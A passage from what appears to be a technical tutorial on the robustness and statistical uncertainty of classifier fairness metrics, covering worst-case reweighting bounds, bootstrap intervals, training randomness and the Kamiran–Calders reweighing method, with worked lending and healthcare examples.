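Raising this rate means moving weight from rejected people to accepted people. The $p_A n_A$ accepted people can take on at most $ε\,p_A n_A$ in total, and the rejected people can give up at most $ε\,(1-p_A)\,n_A$. Whichever amount is smaller sets the limit, so the acceptance rate can rise by at most $ε\min(p_A, 1-p_A)$. By the same argument, group B's rate can fall by at most $ε\min(p_B, 1-p_B)$. The two changes do not compete for weight, since each group has its own total. For any ε up to 1, this gives

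$$\text{worst-case gap} = |p_A - p_B| + ε\,\big[\min(p_A,1-p_A) + \min(p_B,1-p_B)\big].$$

In the running example, both acceptance rates are 50% and the term in square brackets is 1. With ε = 0.2, the worst reweighting gives acceptance rates of 60% and 40%, as happened with the savers. At a fairness tolerance of 0.05, the classifier fails when ε exceeds 0.05. The worst-case impact ratio is $(1-ε)/(1+ε)$, which drops below 0.8 when ε exceeds 1/9, or about 0.11.

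The formula also puts a lower limit on the size of the COMPAS reweighting. The term in brackets is never more than 1, so moving a gap from 0.02 to 0.2 requires a weight bound ε of at least 0.18. With ε = 0.2, the heaviest records count 1.5 times as much as the lightest, which is the correction a dataset would need if some people had been 1.5 times as likely as others to be included.

Holding group totals fixed restricts the search when weights are also bounded, even though changing only the size of a group does not affect the gap. Suppose a classifier accepts 20% of each of two equally large groups, A and B. With ε = 0.2 and fixed totals, the worst-case gap is 0.08. If the totals may change, every accepted person in A can count 1.2 times and every rejected person 0.8 times, with the reverse in B. The acceptance rates are then 27% and 14%, a gap of 0.13.

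For equalized odds, the same argument applies separately to positives and negatives if each group's prevalence is also fixed. The true positive rate gap can grow by at most $ε\,[\min(TPR_A,1-TPR_A) + \min(TPR_B,1-TPR_B)]$, and the false positive rate gap has the same bound with FPR in place of TPR. In the running example, both limits are 0.08 at ε = 0.2. Mandal and colleagues fix only the group totals, so prevalence can change too, which raises the worst case to 0.13. A classifier that makes no mistakes has a worst-case equalized odds gap of zero.

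Some classifiers output a probability of acceptance and leave the decision to a lottery. Here $h(x_i)$ can be anything from 0 to 1, and each $\min$ term in the parity formula becomes the group's mean absolute deviation from its median:

$$\frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i \in g} |h(x_i) - m_g|, \qquad m_g = \text{the median of } h(x_i) \text{ in group } g.$$

This holds because the $\delta_i$ sum to zero, so subtracting $m_g$ from every $h(x_i)$ doesn't change the weighted sum of $\delta_i\,h(x_i)$. The sum is largest when everyone above the median has $\delta_i = ε$ and everyone below it has $\delta_i = -ε$. If half of each group has a 70% chance of acceptance and the other half has a 30% chance, the deviation is 0.2 and the worst-case gap at ε = 0.2 is 0.08. If the lender instead accepts everyone scoring above 50%, the decisions are yes or no again and the worst-case gap rises to 0.2.

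### Which classifiers are fragile

The worst-case gap does not depend on the number of records. A classifier that accepts half of each group has a worst-case gap of 0.2 at ε = 0.2, whether the dataset contains 2,000 people or two million. Collecting more data in the same way reduces sampling error, but it does not correct any bias in the collection process towards some kinds of people.

For yes/no decisions, the worst-case parity gap depends only on the two groups' acceptance rates, not on the features, the labels or the learning algorithm. If half of each group has an even account number, a rule that accepts those people is exactly as fragile as an accurate credit model that accepts half of each group. A fairness method can therefore make a yes/no classifier more robust on this measure only by narrowing the original gap or by moving acceptance rates away from 50%.

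A classifier that accepts everyone or no one has a worst-case gap of zero, but it is useless. One that accepts 4% of each group has a worst-case gap of only 0.016 at ε = 0.2. However, the acceptance rates in that worst case are 4.8% and 3.2%, which gives an impact ratio of 0.67, well below the 0.8 that the four-fifths rule requires. A classifier that accepts 96% of each group has the same worst-case gap but an impact ratio of 0.98.

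The apparent robustness of near-constant classifiers also depends on limiting each record's weight separately. Mandal and colleagues label their results by $\ell_1$ distance, the sum of all the changes in weight. Their per-record bound keeps this sum within ε, but many other reweightings have the same sum and change a few records a lot. Suppose two equally large groups each have an acceptance rate of 4%, and the only limits are fixed group totals and a total change of 0.2. Putting all the extra weight on the accepted people in group A makes them count six times as much as before, which raises the group's acceptance rate from 4% to 24%. The gap between the groups is then 0.2, compared with 0.016 when each record's weight is limited separately.

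### The allowed weights decide the verdict

Without a bound on the weights, a reweighting can give any non-constant classifier a gap of 1 by putting all of one group's weight on an accepted person and all of the other's on a rejected person. Such a pair always exists because the classifier accepts someone and rejects someone. If those two people belong to the same group, anyone from the other group can be paired with whichever of them received the opposite decision.

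Mandal and colleagues prove that their robust training method keeps the gap small under all possible weights. For a classifier with acceptance probabilities, the worst-case gap over all those weights is the largest difference between the probability of anyone in A and that of anyone in B. A guarantee of 0.05 would therefore require giving everyone nearly the same chance of acceptance. Mandal and colleagues impose the weight bound only when they measure robustness in their experiments.

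Other ways of limiting the set lead to different answers. In *Improving Fairness Generalization Through a Sample-Robust Optimization Method*, Aïvodji, Ferry and colleagues (2022) drop records instead of adjusting weights. They find the largest gap on any subset that keeps at least a share $1-d$ of the data by solving an integer program, an optimization problem whose variables must be whole numbers. The program needs only the classifier's decisions, so it works for any type of model.

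In the running example, the worst way to delete 5% of the records is to remove 100 rejected people from group A, which gives the gap of 0.056 described earlier. Removing 91 is enough to push the gap above a tolerance of 0.05. A weight bound below 1 does not cover even one deletion, because a deleted record loses all of its weight.

The table gives the worst-case gaps for the running example under different limits. The classifier and the 2,000 records are the same throughout. The equalized odds gap is the average of the differences in true and false positive rates.

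| What may change | Worst-case parity gap | Worst-case equalized odds gap |
|---|---|---|
| Group sizes only | 0 | 0 |
| Prevalence in each group, with weights within ε = 0.2 | 0.12 | 0 |
| Any weights within ε = 0.2, with group sizes and prevalences fixed | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Any weights within ε = 0.2, with group sizes fixed | 0.20 | 0.13 |
| Deletion of up to 10% of records | 0.125 | 0.20 |
| Any weights at all | 1 | 1 |

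Parity is more fragile than equalized odds when every weight can change by up to 20%, but less fragile when 10% of the records can be deleted. The classifier wrongly rejects only 100 positives in group A and wrongly accepts only 100 negatives in group B, so deleting those 200 records raises A's true positive rate to 1 and lowers B's false positive rate to 0. A bound on relative weights prevents this because it limits how much weight a small set of records can gain or lose.

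The same calculations also give the reweighting that makes a classifier look fairest. A company whose classifier accepts 60% of one group and 40% of another could erase the measured gap with a weight bound of just 0.25. *Exposing the Illusion of Fairness* (2025) studies companies that hide unfairness by choosing which records an auditor receives.

### Tests on four datasets

Mandal and colleagues measured worst-case gaps for several fairness methods on four small datasets:

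- Adult: a balanced sample of 2,020 people, with groups defined by gender
- Communities and Crime: 1,994 US communities, where the task is to predict which have high rates of violent crime and the groups are communities with and without a white majority
- Law School: a balanced sample of 1,823 students, white and non-white
- COMPAS: a sample of 2,000 defendants, white and Black

Mandal and colleagues split each dataset at random into 80% for training and 20% for testing, and repeated this five times. They used a fifth of each training set to choose settings. They compared their own robust training method with logistic regression with no fairness constraint and with three established fairness methods. One, by Kamiran and Calders, alters the training data. Another, by Agarwal and colleagues, adds constraints during training. The third, from *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*,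 adjusts a finished model's decisions.

On the ordinary test data, the robust method and the established methods had nearly the same fairness gaps, except on COMPAS, where the gaps differed by up to 12 percentage points. As ε increased, the gaps in both demographic parity and equalized odds grew for all the methods, but on most datasets they grew noticeably faster for the established methods than for the robust one. An ordinary held-out test would therefore not have shown most of the difference between the methods.

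By the closed form, the worst-case parity gap for yes/no decisions, plotted against ε, is a straight line that starts at the original gap and has slope $\min(p_A,1-p_A) + \min(p_B,1-p_B)$. If two methods start with the same gap, the one with the flatter line must either have acceptance rates further from 50% or randomise some of its decisions. If "balanced" means that about half the labels in the Adult and Law School samples are positive, an accurate classifier there would accept about half the people and have nearly the steepest slope possible. The same methods might look less fragile on the full datasets.

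A reviewer of Mandal and colleagues' paper noticed that the robust classifier's accuracy on Adult and COMPAS was close to, or below, that of always predicting the more common label. One would expect this if the method had gained robustness by moving towards a constant decision or a lottery. Accuracy alone can't confirm that explanation, but publishing the acceptance rates alongside the curves would have settled the question.

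The test sets were also small, with about 400 records each. For two groups of equal size, this gives a parity gap a standard error of up to 0.05 on a single split. Averaging over five splits reduces the error, but small differences between the curves still mean little. The steady growth of the gaps with ε is more reliable, because it follows from the arithmetic.

### Do worst-case weights match any real error?

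The same reviewer's main objection was that the paper argues that fairness data are unreliable because of biased samples and missing or noisy attributes, but does not explain how a set of weights represents any of these problems. After the authors replied, the reviewer accepted that reweighting can model under-representation but remained unconvinced that it can model measurement error, and suggested saying that the method covers only under-representation.

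If a dataset contains too few people of some kind, reweighting can correct this by counting those it does contain more heavily, but it cannot represent people of a kind that is missing altogether. Correcting even a small share of wrong labels can require a large reweighting. Suppose 50 of the 100 negatives whom the classifier accepts in group A really repaid their loans. Only 5% of the group's labels are wrong, but to reproduce the corrected counts by reweighting, the accepted negatives would have to count half as much as before. That requires ε = 0.5, so a certificate for ε = 0.2 would not cover it.

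Even for under-representation, the worst case requires data with too few of the people the classifier would accept in one group and too many in the other. This is unlikely to happen by chance. If a coin toss decided whether each person in the running example counted 1.2 or 0.8 times, the gap would typically move by less than 0.005, compared with 0.2 in the worst case. But the way data are collected can produce this pattern. It would occur, for example, if a lender's records of group A came mostly from a debt advice service and those of group B mostly from holders of premium accounts.

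Fawkes, Andrews and colleagues (2024), in *The Fragility of Fairness*, acknowledge that methods based on sets of distributions can represent many types of bias, but argue that this makes them harder to interpret and less able to use what an analyst knows. Their own method starts from a causal diagram of a particular problem, such as an outcome that stands in for the one of interest, or people who never entered the data. The analyst chooses how severe the problem might be, for example by stating what share of labels could be wrong. An optimisation program then finds the smallest and largest values of the fairness measure that are consistent with the data and the assumptions. Like the linear program, the method needs only each person's group, label and decision, not their features.

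These more specific limits do not always rule out a large fairness gap. Fawkes and colleagues trained a classifier on Adult to satisfy equalized odds, then allowed up to 5% of labels to be wrong and up to 5% of the population to be missing. The upper bound on the equalized odds gap reached its maximum possible value. Small groups partly explain why so little error can have such a large effect. Suppose a dataset of 2,000 people includes only 100 positives from one group, and the classifier accepts 80 of them. If another 105 positives from that group are missing from the data, and the classifier would reject them all, its true positive rate for the group is 0.39 instead of 0.80, although only 5% of the population is missing.

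Across 14 benchmark datasets, Fawkes and colleagues found demographic parity the most robust measure and predictive parity the most fragile. In the running example, however, a 20% weight bound made demographic parity more fragile than equalized odds. The results are compatible because Fawkes and colleagues limit the share of people who are missing or mislabelled, rather than the weights. Like deletions, such errors can be concentrated in the small sets of records that error rates depend on, and wrong labels cannot affect demographic parity.

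An auditor can also make the linear program more realistic by adding facts about the target population. Any known total, such as the share of homeowners in each group according to a census, becomes a linear constraint on the weights. The closed form may no longer apply, but a solver can still find the worst case. In the running example, adding the constraint that prevalence is 0.5 in both groups reduces the worst-case parity gap at ε = 0.2 from 0.20 to 0.08.

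## Measuring how much a fairness score moves under random resampling

A worst-case search looks for weights that chance would almost never produce, but a fairness score also depends on which people happened to end up in the data. For the demographic parity gap, a short formula gives the typical size of this effect. For other measures, one can estimate it by repeatedly resampling the data and recalculating the score.

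### The standard error of a parity gap

Suppose a classifier accepts the same share $p$ of two populations, A and B. The decision about a randomly chosen person is 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise, so its variance is $p(1-p)$. Averaging over $n_A$ people divides the variance by $n_A$. The samples from the two groups are independent, so their variances add up, and the standard error of the difference in acceptance rates is

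$$SE = \sqrt{p(1-p)\left(\frac{1}{n_A}+\frac{1}{n_B}\right)}.$$

If the acceptance rates differ, each group adds its own term, $p_g(1-p_g)/n_g$, to the variance of the measured difference. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues, 2025) proves that this difference is approximately normal in large samples, so about 95% of such samples give a difference within 1.96 standard errors of the true one.

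The table assumes that $p = 0.5$ and that the true gap is zero. The third column shows how often the measured gap would exceed a fairness tolerance of 0.05 by chance alone.

| Group sizes | Standard error | Chance of a measured gap above 0.05 | Worst-case gap at ε = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 900 and 100 | 0.053 | 34% | 0.20 |
| 500 and 500 | 0.032 | 11% | 0.20 |
| 1,000 and 1,000 | 0.022 | 2.5% | 0.20 |
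| 5,000 and 5,000 | 0.010 | less than one in a million | 0.20 |

The first two rows have the same total number of people, but the error is two thirds larger when one group has only 100. Adding 9,000 people to the larger group would reduce the error only from 0.053 to 0.050.

The last column, calculated from the closed form for worst-case weights, stays at 0.20 however much data there is. A lender whose data came from the wrong population can therefore measure a gap very precisely even though that gap does not apply to its customers.

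Small samples make fair classifiers look slightly unfair on average, because people usually report the gap as an absolute value, so chance differences in either direction count as positive. A classifier with no true gap shows an average gap of 0.025 with 500 people in each group, and 0.042 with 900 in one group and 100 in the other.

Error rates are harder to measure because each is calculated from only part of a group. If half of each group of 500 is positive and the true positive rate is 0.8 in both, the difference in true positive rates has a standard error of 0.036. If a group contains only 10 positives, the standard error of that group's rate alone is 0.13.

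The impact ratio is least reliable when acceptance is rare. Suppose a classifier accepts 4% of each of two populations and an auditor samples 500 people from each, which gives about 20 acceptances per group. The standard error of the difference in acceptance rates is only 0.012, but the measured impact ratio would fall below 0.8 in nearly half of such samples. The EEOC's guidelines address this problem with an exception for small numbers.

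### The bootstrap and repeated splits

The bootstrap estimates the same error without a formula, which helps with measures such as the largest gap among several groups. For a fixed classifier, it works as follows:

1. Record the classifier's decisions on the $n$ test records.
2. Draw $n$ records at random with replacement. About 37% of the original records do not come up at all.
3. Calculate the difference between the groups on the new sample, keeping its sign.
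4. Repeat this at least 1,000 times. The standard deviation of the results estimates the standard error, and the middle 95% of them form an interval.

A bootstrap resample weights each record by the number of times it is drawn, which has a standard deviation of about 1. In the earlier example, where a coin toss decided whether each person counted 1.2 or 0.8 times, the weights had a standard deviation of 0.2. The bootstrap therefore moves the gap about five times as much, by 0.022 instead of 0.0045 in the running example.

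Keeping the sign matters because absolute values can't fall below zero. An interval built from them would almost never include zero, even for a perfectly fair classifier.

Ferrara and colleagues found that bootstrap intervals matched those from the formula for moderate and large groups. Both methods fail badly for tiny groups. One group in their Adult data consisted of two girls under 18 in the "Other" race category, and the classifier rejected both. Resampling two rejected people always produces two rejected people, so the bootstrap showed no uncertainty about the group's acceptance rate. Its interval for the difference between that rate and everyone else's was −0.204 to −0.192. The formula gave the same interval because $p(1-p)$ is zero when the acceptance rate $p$ is zero.

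Repeated train-test splits measure how much the fairness gap varies when both the classifier and the test records change. The analyst divides the data at random, trains a classifier on one part, measures its gap on the other, then repeats this with a new division.

These results are not independent, because every split reuses the same data. If each test set contains a third of the records, any two test sets share about a third of their records. Averaging over hundreds of splits removes the chance variation from dividing the dataset but not from collecting it.

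### How wide should the spread be?

In the experiments described earlier, Ehyaei and colleagues computed fairness for 10,000 samples of 1,000 records each, either holding the classifier fixed or retraining it each time. The eight datasets were Adult, Law School, American Community Survey income data, celebrity photographs, and data on bank marketing, home equity credit, health insurance claims and medical spending. The researchers single out the home equity data for its large variability.

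They present the spreads as shaded bands without giving numbers, but the standard error can be used to estimate their width. Their settings specify samples of 1,000 people balanced between the two groups, so if a classifier accepts half of each group, the signed gap in acceptance rates has a standard error of 0.032. The captions describe the bands as showing the range of results, and the most extreme of 10,000 draws from a normal distribution lie almost four standard errors from the centre. The signed gap should therefore span about 0.24 for a fixed classifier when only the sample changes. The middle 95% of results would span only about 0.12.

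A wide band is thus normal for samples of this size and isn't evidence that a classifier is unusually fragile. But because the band is wide, one audit of 1,000 people can't reliably distinguish a gap of 0.02 from a gap of 0.06.

For the retrained classifiers, any spread beyond what the formula predicts could come from real differences between them or from smaller test sets. The settings list an 80/20 split between training and test data. If the split was made within each sample, only 200 people were left for measuring fairness, which gives a standard error of 0.071.

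### Tuning and the order of the data

Some of the variation between splits may come from careless training. In a comparison of fairness interventions by Friedler and colleagues (2019), both fairness and accuracy varied greatly from one train-test split to another. In *FairPrep*, Schelter, He and colleagues (2019) inspected the code behind that comparison and found that it tuned the settings of the fairness interventions but left the ordinary learning algorithms at their defaults. It also chose settings by their results on the test set, which makes the chosen settings look better than they are.

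Schelter and colleagues tested the effect of tuning in 1,344 experiments on German Credit, a dataset of 1,000 people labelled by credit risk, with groups defined by sex. They trained logistic regression and decision trees with and without tuning, combined them with several fairness interventions, and repeated this with 16 random seeds. In many but not all cases, the tuned models were more accurate and their fairness varied less.

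Schelter and colleagues write in their abstract that the earlier variability was often an artifact of missing tuning, but in their results section they write only that it might be. The weaker claim fits the evidence better. Their experiments covered one small dataset, and they could not reproduce the earlier results directly, partly because the earlier code did not fix its random seeds. They did see similar variation with default settings.

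Tuning can't remove the sampling error either. Each test set had 200 people. If 60 of them were women and a model accepted 70% of each sex, the standard error of the parity gap would be 0.07. A model that accepted 95% of each sex would have a standard error of 0.034. Some of the improvement from tuning could therefore come from a change in acceptance rates, so reporting those rates next to the spread would help.

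In another experiment, some of the variation came from models that had failed to train, so the spread is a poor guide to the fairness of a working model. On a dataset of 118 firefighters seeking promotion, logistic regression often scored below 50% accuracy when Schelter and colleagues left the numerical features on their original scales, while decision trees were unaffected.

Even with good settings and a fixed split, a neural network's fairness can change between training runs. Training starts from random weights and goes through the data many times, each time in a new random order. Ganesh, Chang and colleagues (2023), in *On The Impact of Machine Learning Randomness on Group Fairness*, separated these two sources of randomness. They trained a small network to predict income from American Community Survey data, with 50 runs varying both the starting weights and the order, 50 varying only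 the weights and 50 varying only the order. They measured equalized odds by averaging the differences between women and men in true and false positive rates.

Changing only the data order produced about as wide a spread in fairness scores as changing both the order and the starting weights, while changing only the starting weights produced a much smaller spread. When the order was fixed, the scores of runs with different starting weights rose and fell together during training, with an average correlation of about 0.94. Overall performance was far more stable than fairness. Ganesh and colleagues attribute this difference to under-represented groups, whose predictions change more readily as training continues. They also find that the records seen most recently in training influence the fairness gap most.

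All these runs used the same test records, so the spread comes from differences in how the trained networks treated the groups, not from measuring different people. Someone who trains 50 networks and keeps the one with the smallest gap will get some real improvement, but part of the apparent improvement will be luck with the test set. Finding out how much remains requires testing that network on new records.

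Random variation between training runs can also undermine claims that a method reduces bias. Ganesh and colleagues cite a study of clinical text by Amir and colleagues, who found no statistically significant benefit from such methods once they accounted for this variation.

Training a large model 50 times may take too much compute. Ganesh and colleagues propose measuring the gap after each pass through the data in a single run, once accuracy has settled, and using that variation as a substitute for variation across runs. They also show that deliberately ordering the training data can raise or lower the gap within one pass, with little effect on overall performance. A developer could use this to improve fairness, or to make a model look fair just before an audit.

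### Fixed thresholds and intervals

A common audit rule flags any group whose acceptance rate differs from everyone else's by more than a fixed amount, regardless of its size. To test this rule, Ferrara and colleagues made 20 random splits of COMPAS and of Adult, trained a new model on each, and examined groups defined by combinations of race, age and sex. They compared a threshold of ±0.1 with a test that flags a group only if the 95% interval for the difference excludes zero.

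For one small COMPAS group, the threshold flagged a violation in about half the splits, while the interval included zero in all of them. For one large Adult group, the threshold did not flag the gap because it was below 0.1, but the interval excluded zero. For another Adult group, the results of both methods varied from split to split.

In *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, a doctoral thesis that includes this work, Ferrara (2026) argues that standard metrics often flag noise in small groups and miss real disparities in large ones. That is a fair criticism of the threshold, but the interval test's consistency does not make it right, since a test that never flags anyone is also consistent.

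For a group of 50 people, half of whom the classifier accepts, compared with a very large remainder, the standard error of the measured gap is about 0.07. If the true gap is 0.1, the threshold flags the group half the time, because the measured gap is equally likely to fall above or below 0.1. The interval test needs a measured gap of at least 0.14, so it flags the group only about 29% of the time. If there is no true gap, the interval test raises a false alarm 5% of the time, compared with 16% for the threshold.

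For groups in which any of the relevant counts falls below 30, Ferrara and colleagues switch to a Bayesian interval. In effect, it adds one imaginary accepted person and one imaginary rejected person to each group, then calculates the range of acceptance rates plausible given the enlarged counts. For the two girls in Adult, this gives a difference between −0.190 and 0.488, which much better reflects how little two people can tell us. But the imaginary people pull the estimate towards 50% acceptance. When Ferrara and colleagues used the training data to set the starting assumptions instead, one version of the interval ran from −0.240 to 0.014.

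Some groups are too small for any result to count as evidence. If a classifier rejects 90% of people overall, a group needs at least 35 members, all rejected, before the test can find that it is disadvantaged. This is because, at that rate, 35 people would all be rejected by chance about 2.5% of the time. Ferrara and colleagues publish curves showing the minimum for other rejection rates and group sizes, which an auditor can consult before collecting data.

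The test also checks whether the gap is exactly zero, but a certificate usually concerns whether the gap is within a tolerance τ. With 5,000 people in each group and acceptance rates near 50%, a gap of 0.03 is three standard errors from zero and counts as a violation, although a lender with a tolerance of 0.05 would accept it. Using the same interval, one can instead pass the classifier if the whole interval lies between −τ and τ, and fail it if the whole interval lies outside that range. Otherwise the result is inconclusive.

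By this standard, the running example passes at a tolerance of 0.05 when each group has 1,000 people, since the interval is 0 ± 0.044. With 500 per group, the interval is 0 ± 0.062, so the result is undecided. At acceptance rates of 50%, a classifier with a measured gap of zero needs about 770 people per group to pass. If one group has fewer than 385 people, the classifier can't pass, no matter how large the other group is.

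### Random subsets that share features

Random draws keep the mix of people roughly the same. In *Fairness Through Matching*, Kim, Kong and colleagues (2025) instead multiplied each feature in a dataset by a random coefficient, added up the products for each person, and kept everyone whose total was at least zero. The people in such a subset tend to have features in common. Kim and colleagues created 1,000 such subsets of the test data for each of four datasets: Adult, German Credit, Dutch census data and bank marketing data.

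The experiment compared three existing fairness methods with the paper's own matching method, which trains a model to give similar scores to similar people from different groups. To make the comparison fair, it held the overall gap in average scores at the same level for every method: 0.06 on Adult, 0.01 on German Credit, 0.07 on the Dutch data and 0.04 on the bank data. Gaps in average scores can differ from gaps in acceptance rates. Every method had some subsets with unusually large gaps, but the matching method had the fewest on every dataset.

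The subsets are smaller than the full test set, so some of these outliers would occur even if the features didn't matter. An auditor can check this by drawing random subsets of the same sizes. In theory, the gap in a random half of the test set differs from the gap in the full set by about one standard error of the full-set gap. If halves chosen by features vary much more than that, the classifier probably treats the groups differently in different parts of the data.

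Subsets based on a single feature are easier to interpret. Kim and colleagues measured the gap in acceptance rates between men and women separately for married and unmarried people in the Dutch data, with the overall gap in average scores at 0.12. Depending on the method, the gap in acceptance rates ranged from 0.20 to 0.37 among married people and from 0.06 to 0.13 among unmarried people. A population with more married people could therefore have a much larger gap under the same classifier. The bootstrap would not reveal this, because its samples contain about the same share of married people as the original data.

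### A procedure for resampling

1. **Decide what stays fixed.** If the lender will use a finished model, keep its decisions and bootstrap the test records. If it will refit the model, repeat the whole process on new splits, including data cleaning and tuning. For a neural network, also retrain several times on one split to see how much variation comes from training alone.

2. **Resample whatever entered the data independently.** The American Community Survey samples households, whose members often resemble one another. Drawing individuals would understate the error, so draw whole households.

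3. **Repeat often enough to measure the spread.** A bootstrap of a fixed classifier is cheap, so 1,000 draws or more is reasonable. When retraining is expensive, 20 runs estimate the standard deviation to within about 16%, and 50 runs to within about 10%. More repetitions make this estimate more precise, but they do not reduce the uncertainty that comes from having limited data.

4. **Compare methods on the same splits.** The luck of a particular test set then affects both methods, and much of it cancels out when one subtracts their gaps.

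5. **Report the signed difference and its interval.** Include the acceptance rates and the number of people in each group. For equalized odds, give the numbers of positives and negatives as well. State the tolerance, and say whether the classifier passes, fails or remains undecided.

6. **Treat small groups separately.** Use a Bayesian interval when a group has fewer than about 30 accepted or rejected people, and report the smallest gap that the data could have detected. If the group is too small to detect a gap that would matter, collect more records from that group.

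7. **Allow for the number of groups.** Dividing Adult by five races, four age bands and two sexes gives up to 40 groups. Testing each at the 5% level would produce about two false alarms even if the classifier treated everyone alike. Bootstrapping the largest deviation across all the groups, measured in standard errors, gives a stricter cutoff that accounts for this.

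## Retraining after group proportions or sample weights change

A learning algorithm minimizes weighted error on the training data, so retraining with new weights can move the boundary between acceptance and rejection. A change in group proportions can therefore change the fairness gap after retraining, even though it can't change the gap of a fixed classifier.

Suppose a lender sorts applicants into three credit bands, and its algorithm accepts a band if more than half of the people in it repay. The algorithm doesn't use group membership. Group A has 30% of its people in the high band, 40% in the middle and 30% in the low band. Group B has 50%, 20% and 30%. Most people in the high band repay and most in the low band default. In the middle band, 60% of A's members repay, compared with 35% of B's.

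With 1,000 people in each group, the middle band has 600 people, of whom 310 repay. Because more than half repay, the classifier accepts the band. Both groups then have a 70% acceptance rate, so demographic parity holds. If group B doubles in size and repayment rates within each group stay the same, the middle band has 800 people, of whom 380 repay. That is less than half, so the retrained classifier rejects the band. The acceptance rates fall to 30% in A and 50% in B, a gap of 20 percentage points.

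If the algorithm could use group membership, it would accept the middle band in A and reject it in B, whatever the group sizes. The gap would be 0.20 before and after the shift. Apart from sampling error, group sizes affect retraining only when the groups have to share one rule but the best rule for each group is different.

For models with smoothly adjustable parameters, such as logistic regression, one can estimate the effect of new weights without retraining. Yao and Liu (2023), in *On the Cause of Unfairness*, derive an approximation which, for small changes $\Delta u_i$ in the training weights, amounts to

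$$\Delta\,\mathrm{gap} \approx -\,\nabla \mathrm{gap}(\theta)^{\top} H^{-1} \sum_i \Delta u_i\, \nabla \ell_i(\theta).$$

$\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, $\ell_i$ is the loss on record $i$, and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the total weighted loss. The sum gives the direction in which the reweighted records push the parameters. Multiplying by $H^{-1}$ turns this into a change in the parameters, and $\nabla \mathrm{gap}$ turns that into a change in the fairness gap. Yes/no decisions have no useful slope, so Yao and Liu use a smooth version of the gap, based on the model's scores for validation records.

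The formula can rank training records by their effect on fairness, but it can miss sudden changes. In the lender's case, the gap stays at zero until group B has about 1,333 members, then jumps to 0.20.

### The reweighing formula

Faisal Kamiran and Toon Calders devised the best-known way of choosing training weights for fairness, usually called reweighing. Each record in group $a$ with label $y$ gets the weight

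$$\text{weight}(a, y) = \frac{P(a)\,P(y)}{P(a, y)}.$$

The numerator is the share of the data that would have this group and label if the two were unrelated. The denominator is the actual share. Suppose 360 of the 600 people in group A have positive labels, and 120 of the 400 people in group B do.

| Group and label | People | Share if unrelated | Actual share | Weight | Weighted count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
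| A, positive | 360 | 0.288 | 0.36 | 0.80 | 288 |
| A, negative | 240 | 0.312 | 0.24 | 1.30 | 312 |
| B, positive | 120 | 0.192 | 0.12 | 1.60 | 192 |
| B, negative | 280 | 0.208 | 0.28 | 0.74 | 208 |

Reweighing changes the prevalence from 60% in A and 30% in B to 48% in both. It doesn't change the group sizes, the total number of positives, or the features of the positives and negatives in each group. It therefore applies an artificial prevalence shift to the training data.

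For learning algorithms that don't accept weights, the software package *fairmodels* (2021) offers resampling to the same counts. In this example, resampling would drop 72 of A's positives and 72 of B's negatives, and repeat 72 of A's negatives and 72 of B's positives. Uniform resampling picks these records at random, while preferential resampling uses a second classifier's scores to pick records near the acceptance cutoff.

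### Why equal prevalence in training does not give equal predictions

*Through the Data Management Lens* (2021) explains the reasoning behind reweighing. If predictions approximate the labels reasonably well, and those labels are unrelated to group in the training data, then the predictions should also be unrelated to group. Kamiran and Calders supported this with experiments in which the resulting classifiers satisfied demographic parity.

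The labels are unrelated to group only in the weighted data, but the lender will apply the classifier to the unweighted population. Suppose the trained classifier has a true positive rate of 0.8 and a false positive rate of 0.2 in both groups. On the weighted data it accepts 48.8% of each group. On the unweighted population, where prevalence is 60% in A and 30% in B, it accepts 56% of A and 38% of B, a gap of 0.18. A classifier that predicted every label correctly would make the same decisions under any positive weights, and its gap in that population would be 0.30.

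The effect of reweighing is easiest to see in a model that uses group membership and outputs accurate probabilities. Training on the weighted data multiplies each person's predicted odds of being positive by the ratio of positive-class weight to negative-class weight in their group, which is 0.80/1.30, or 0.62, in group A and 1.60/0.74, or 2.15, in group B. If the lender accepts everyone who scores above 50%, people in A now need a true chance of repaying above 62%, while people in B need one above only 32%. Reweighing works much like setting a separate threshold for each group. A model that doesn't use group membership can make this adjustment only through features correlated with it.

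### Which group pays for the improvement

Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Reweighting is not Harmless*, express the same adjustment as a shift in log-odds:

$$\text{shift}_g = \ln\frac{P(Y=1)}{P(Y=0)} - \ln\frac{P(Y=1 \mid G=g)}{P(Y=0 \mid G=g)}.$$

Groups with above-average prevalence get lower scores, and the others get higher ones. A small group's scores usually shift the most, because the overall prevalence is closer to the larger group's. In the worked example, scores shift by −0.49 for group A and +0.77 for group B.

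To measure the consequences, Ionescu and colleagues simulated 3,000 populations of 10,000 people for each of six combinations of group size and prevalence. Group A made up a fifth or half of the population and had a prevalence of 7%, 10% or 13.5%, while prevalence in group B was always 10%. They had healthcare in mind, where a positive prediction can lead to treatment and a missed case can be dangerous.

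When group A had the higher prevalence, reweighing reduced the demographic parity gap of a logistic regression from 4.1 to 2.1 percentage points. The shift formula accounts for the remaining gap. In the simulation, a person in A had log-odds 0.7 higher than a person in B with the same features. The weights correct only for the difference in overall prevalence, which is 0.34 in log-odds, about half of the 0.7.

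The gap in true positive rates narrowed more, but often because one group did worse. When A was a minority with the higher prevalence, the share of its cases that the model missed rose from 30.7% to 36.8%, or about 82 more missed cases per 10,000 members. That rise accounted for 74% of the narrowing. When the higher-prevalence group was the majority, its share of missed cases rose by only 2 percentage points, which accounted for 15% of the narrowing. Overall accuracy changed by less than 0.1 points in every condition, so comparing accuracy before and after would not have revealed the increase in missed cases.

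Reweighing had similar drawbacks for five other types of classifier. When A was a minority with higher prevalence, a decision tree's true positive rates for the two groups differed by only 0.3 points before reweighing and by 4.3 points in the opposite direction afterward.

The harm in the simulation occurred with accurate labels. Ionescu and colleagues point out that in practice, doctors may under-record postpartum depression in minority groups, whose members are less likely to be screened. Recorded prevalence would then be too low, and reweighing might correct the error by raising the group's predicted risk. An analyst needs to judge label quality before deciding whether to reweigh.

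### Training with part of a group missing

Reweighing may also help when the training data contain too few people of some kind. Sharma, Deshpande and Ratn (2023), in *On Comparing Fair Classifiers under Data Bias*, tested this by damaging training data in three ways, using a model of bias by Avrim Blum and Kevin Stangl:

- They kept each positive from the disadvantaged group with probability $β_{pos}$ and dropped the rest.
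- They kept each negative from that group with probability $β_{neg}$.
- In separate runs, they changed each positive label in that group to negative with probability $ν$.

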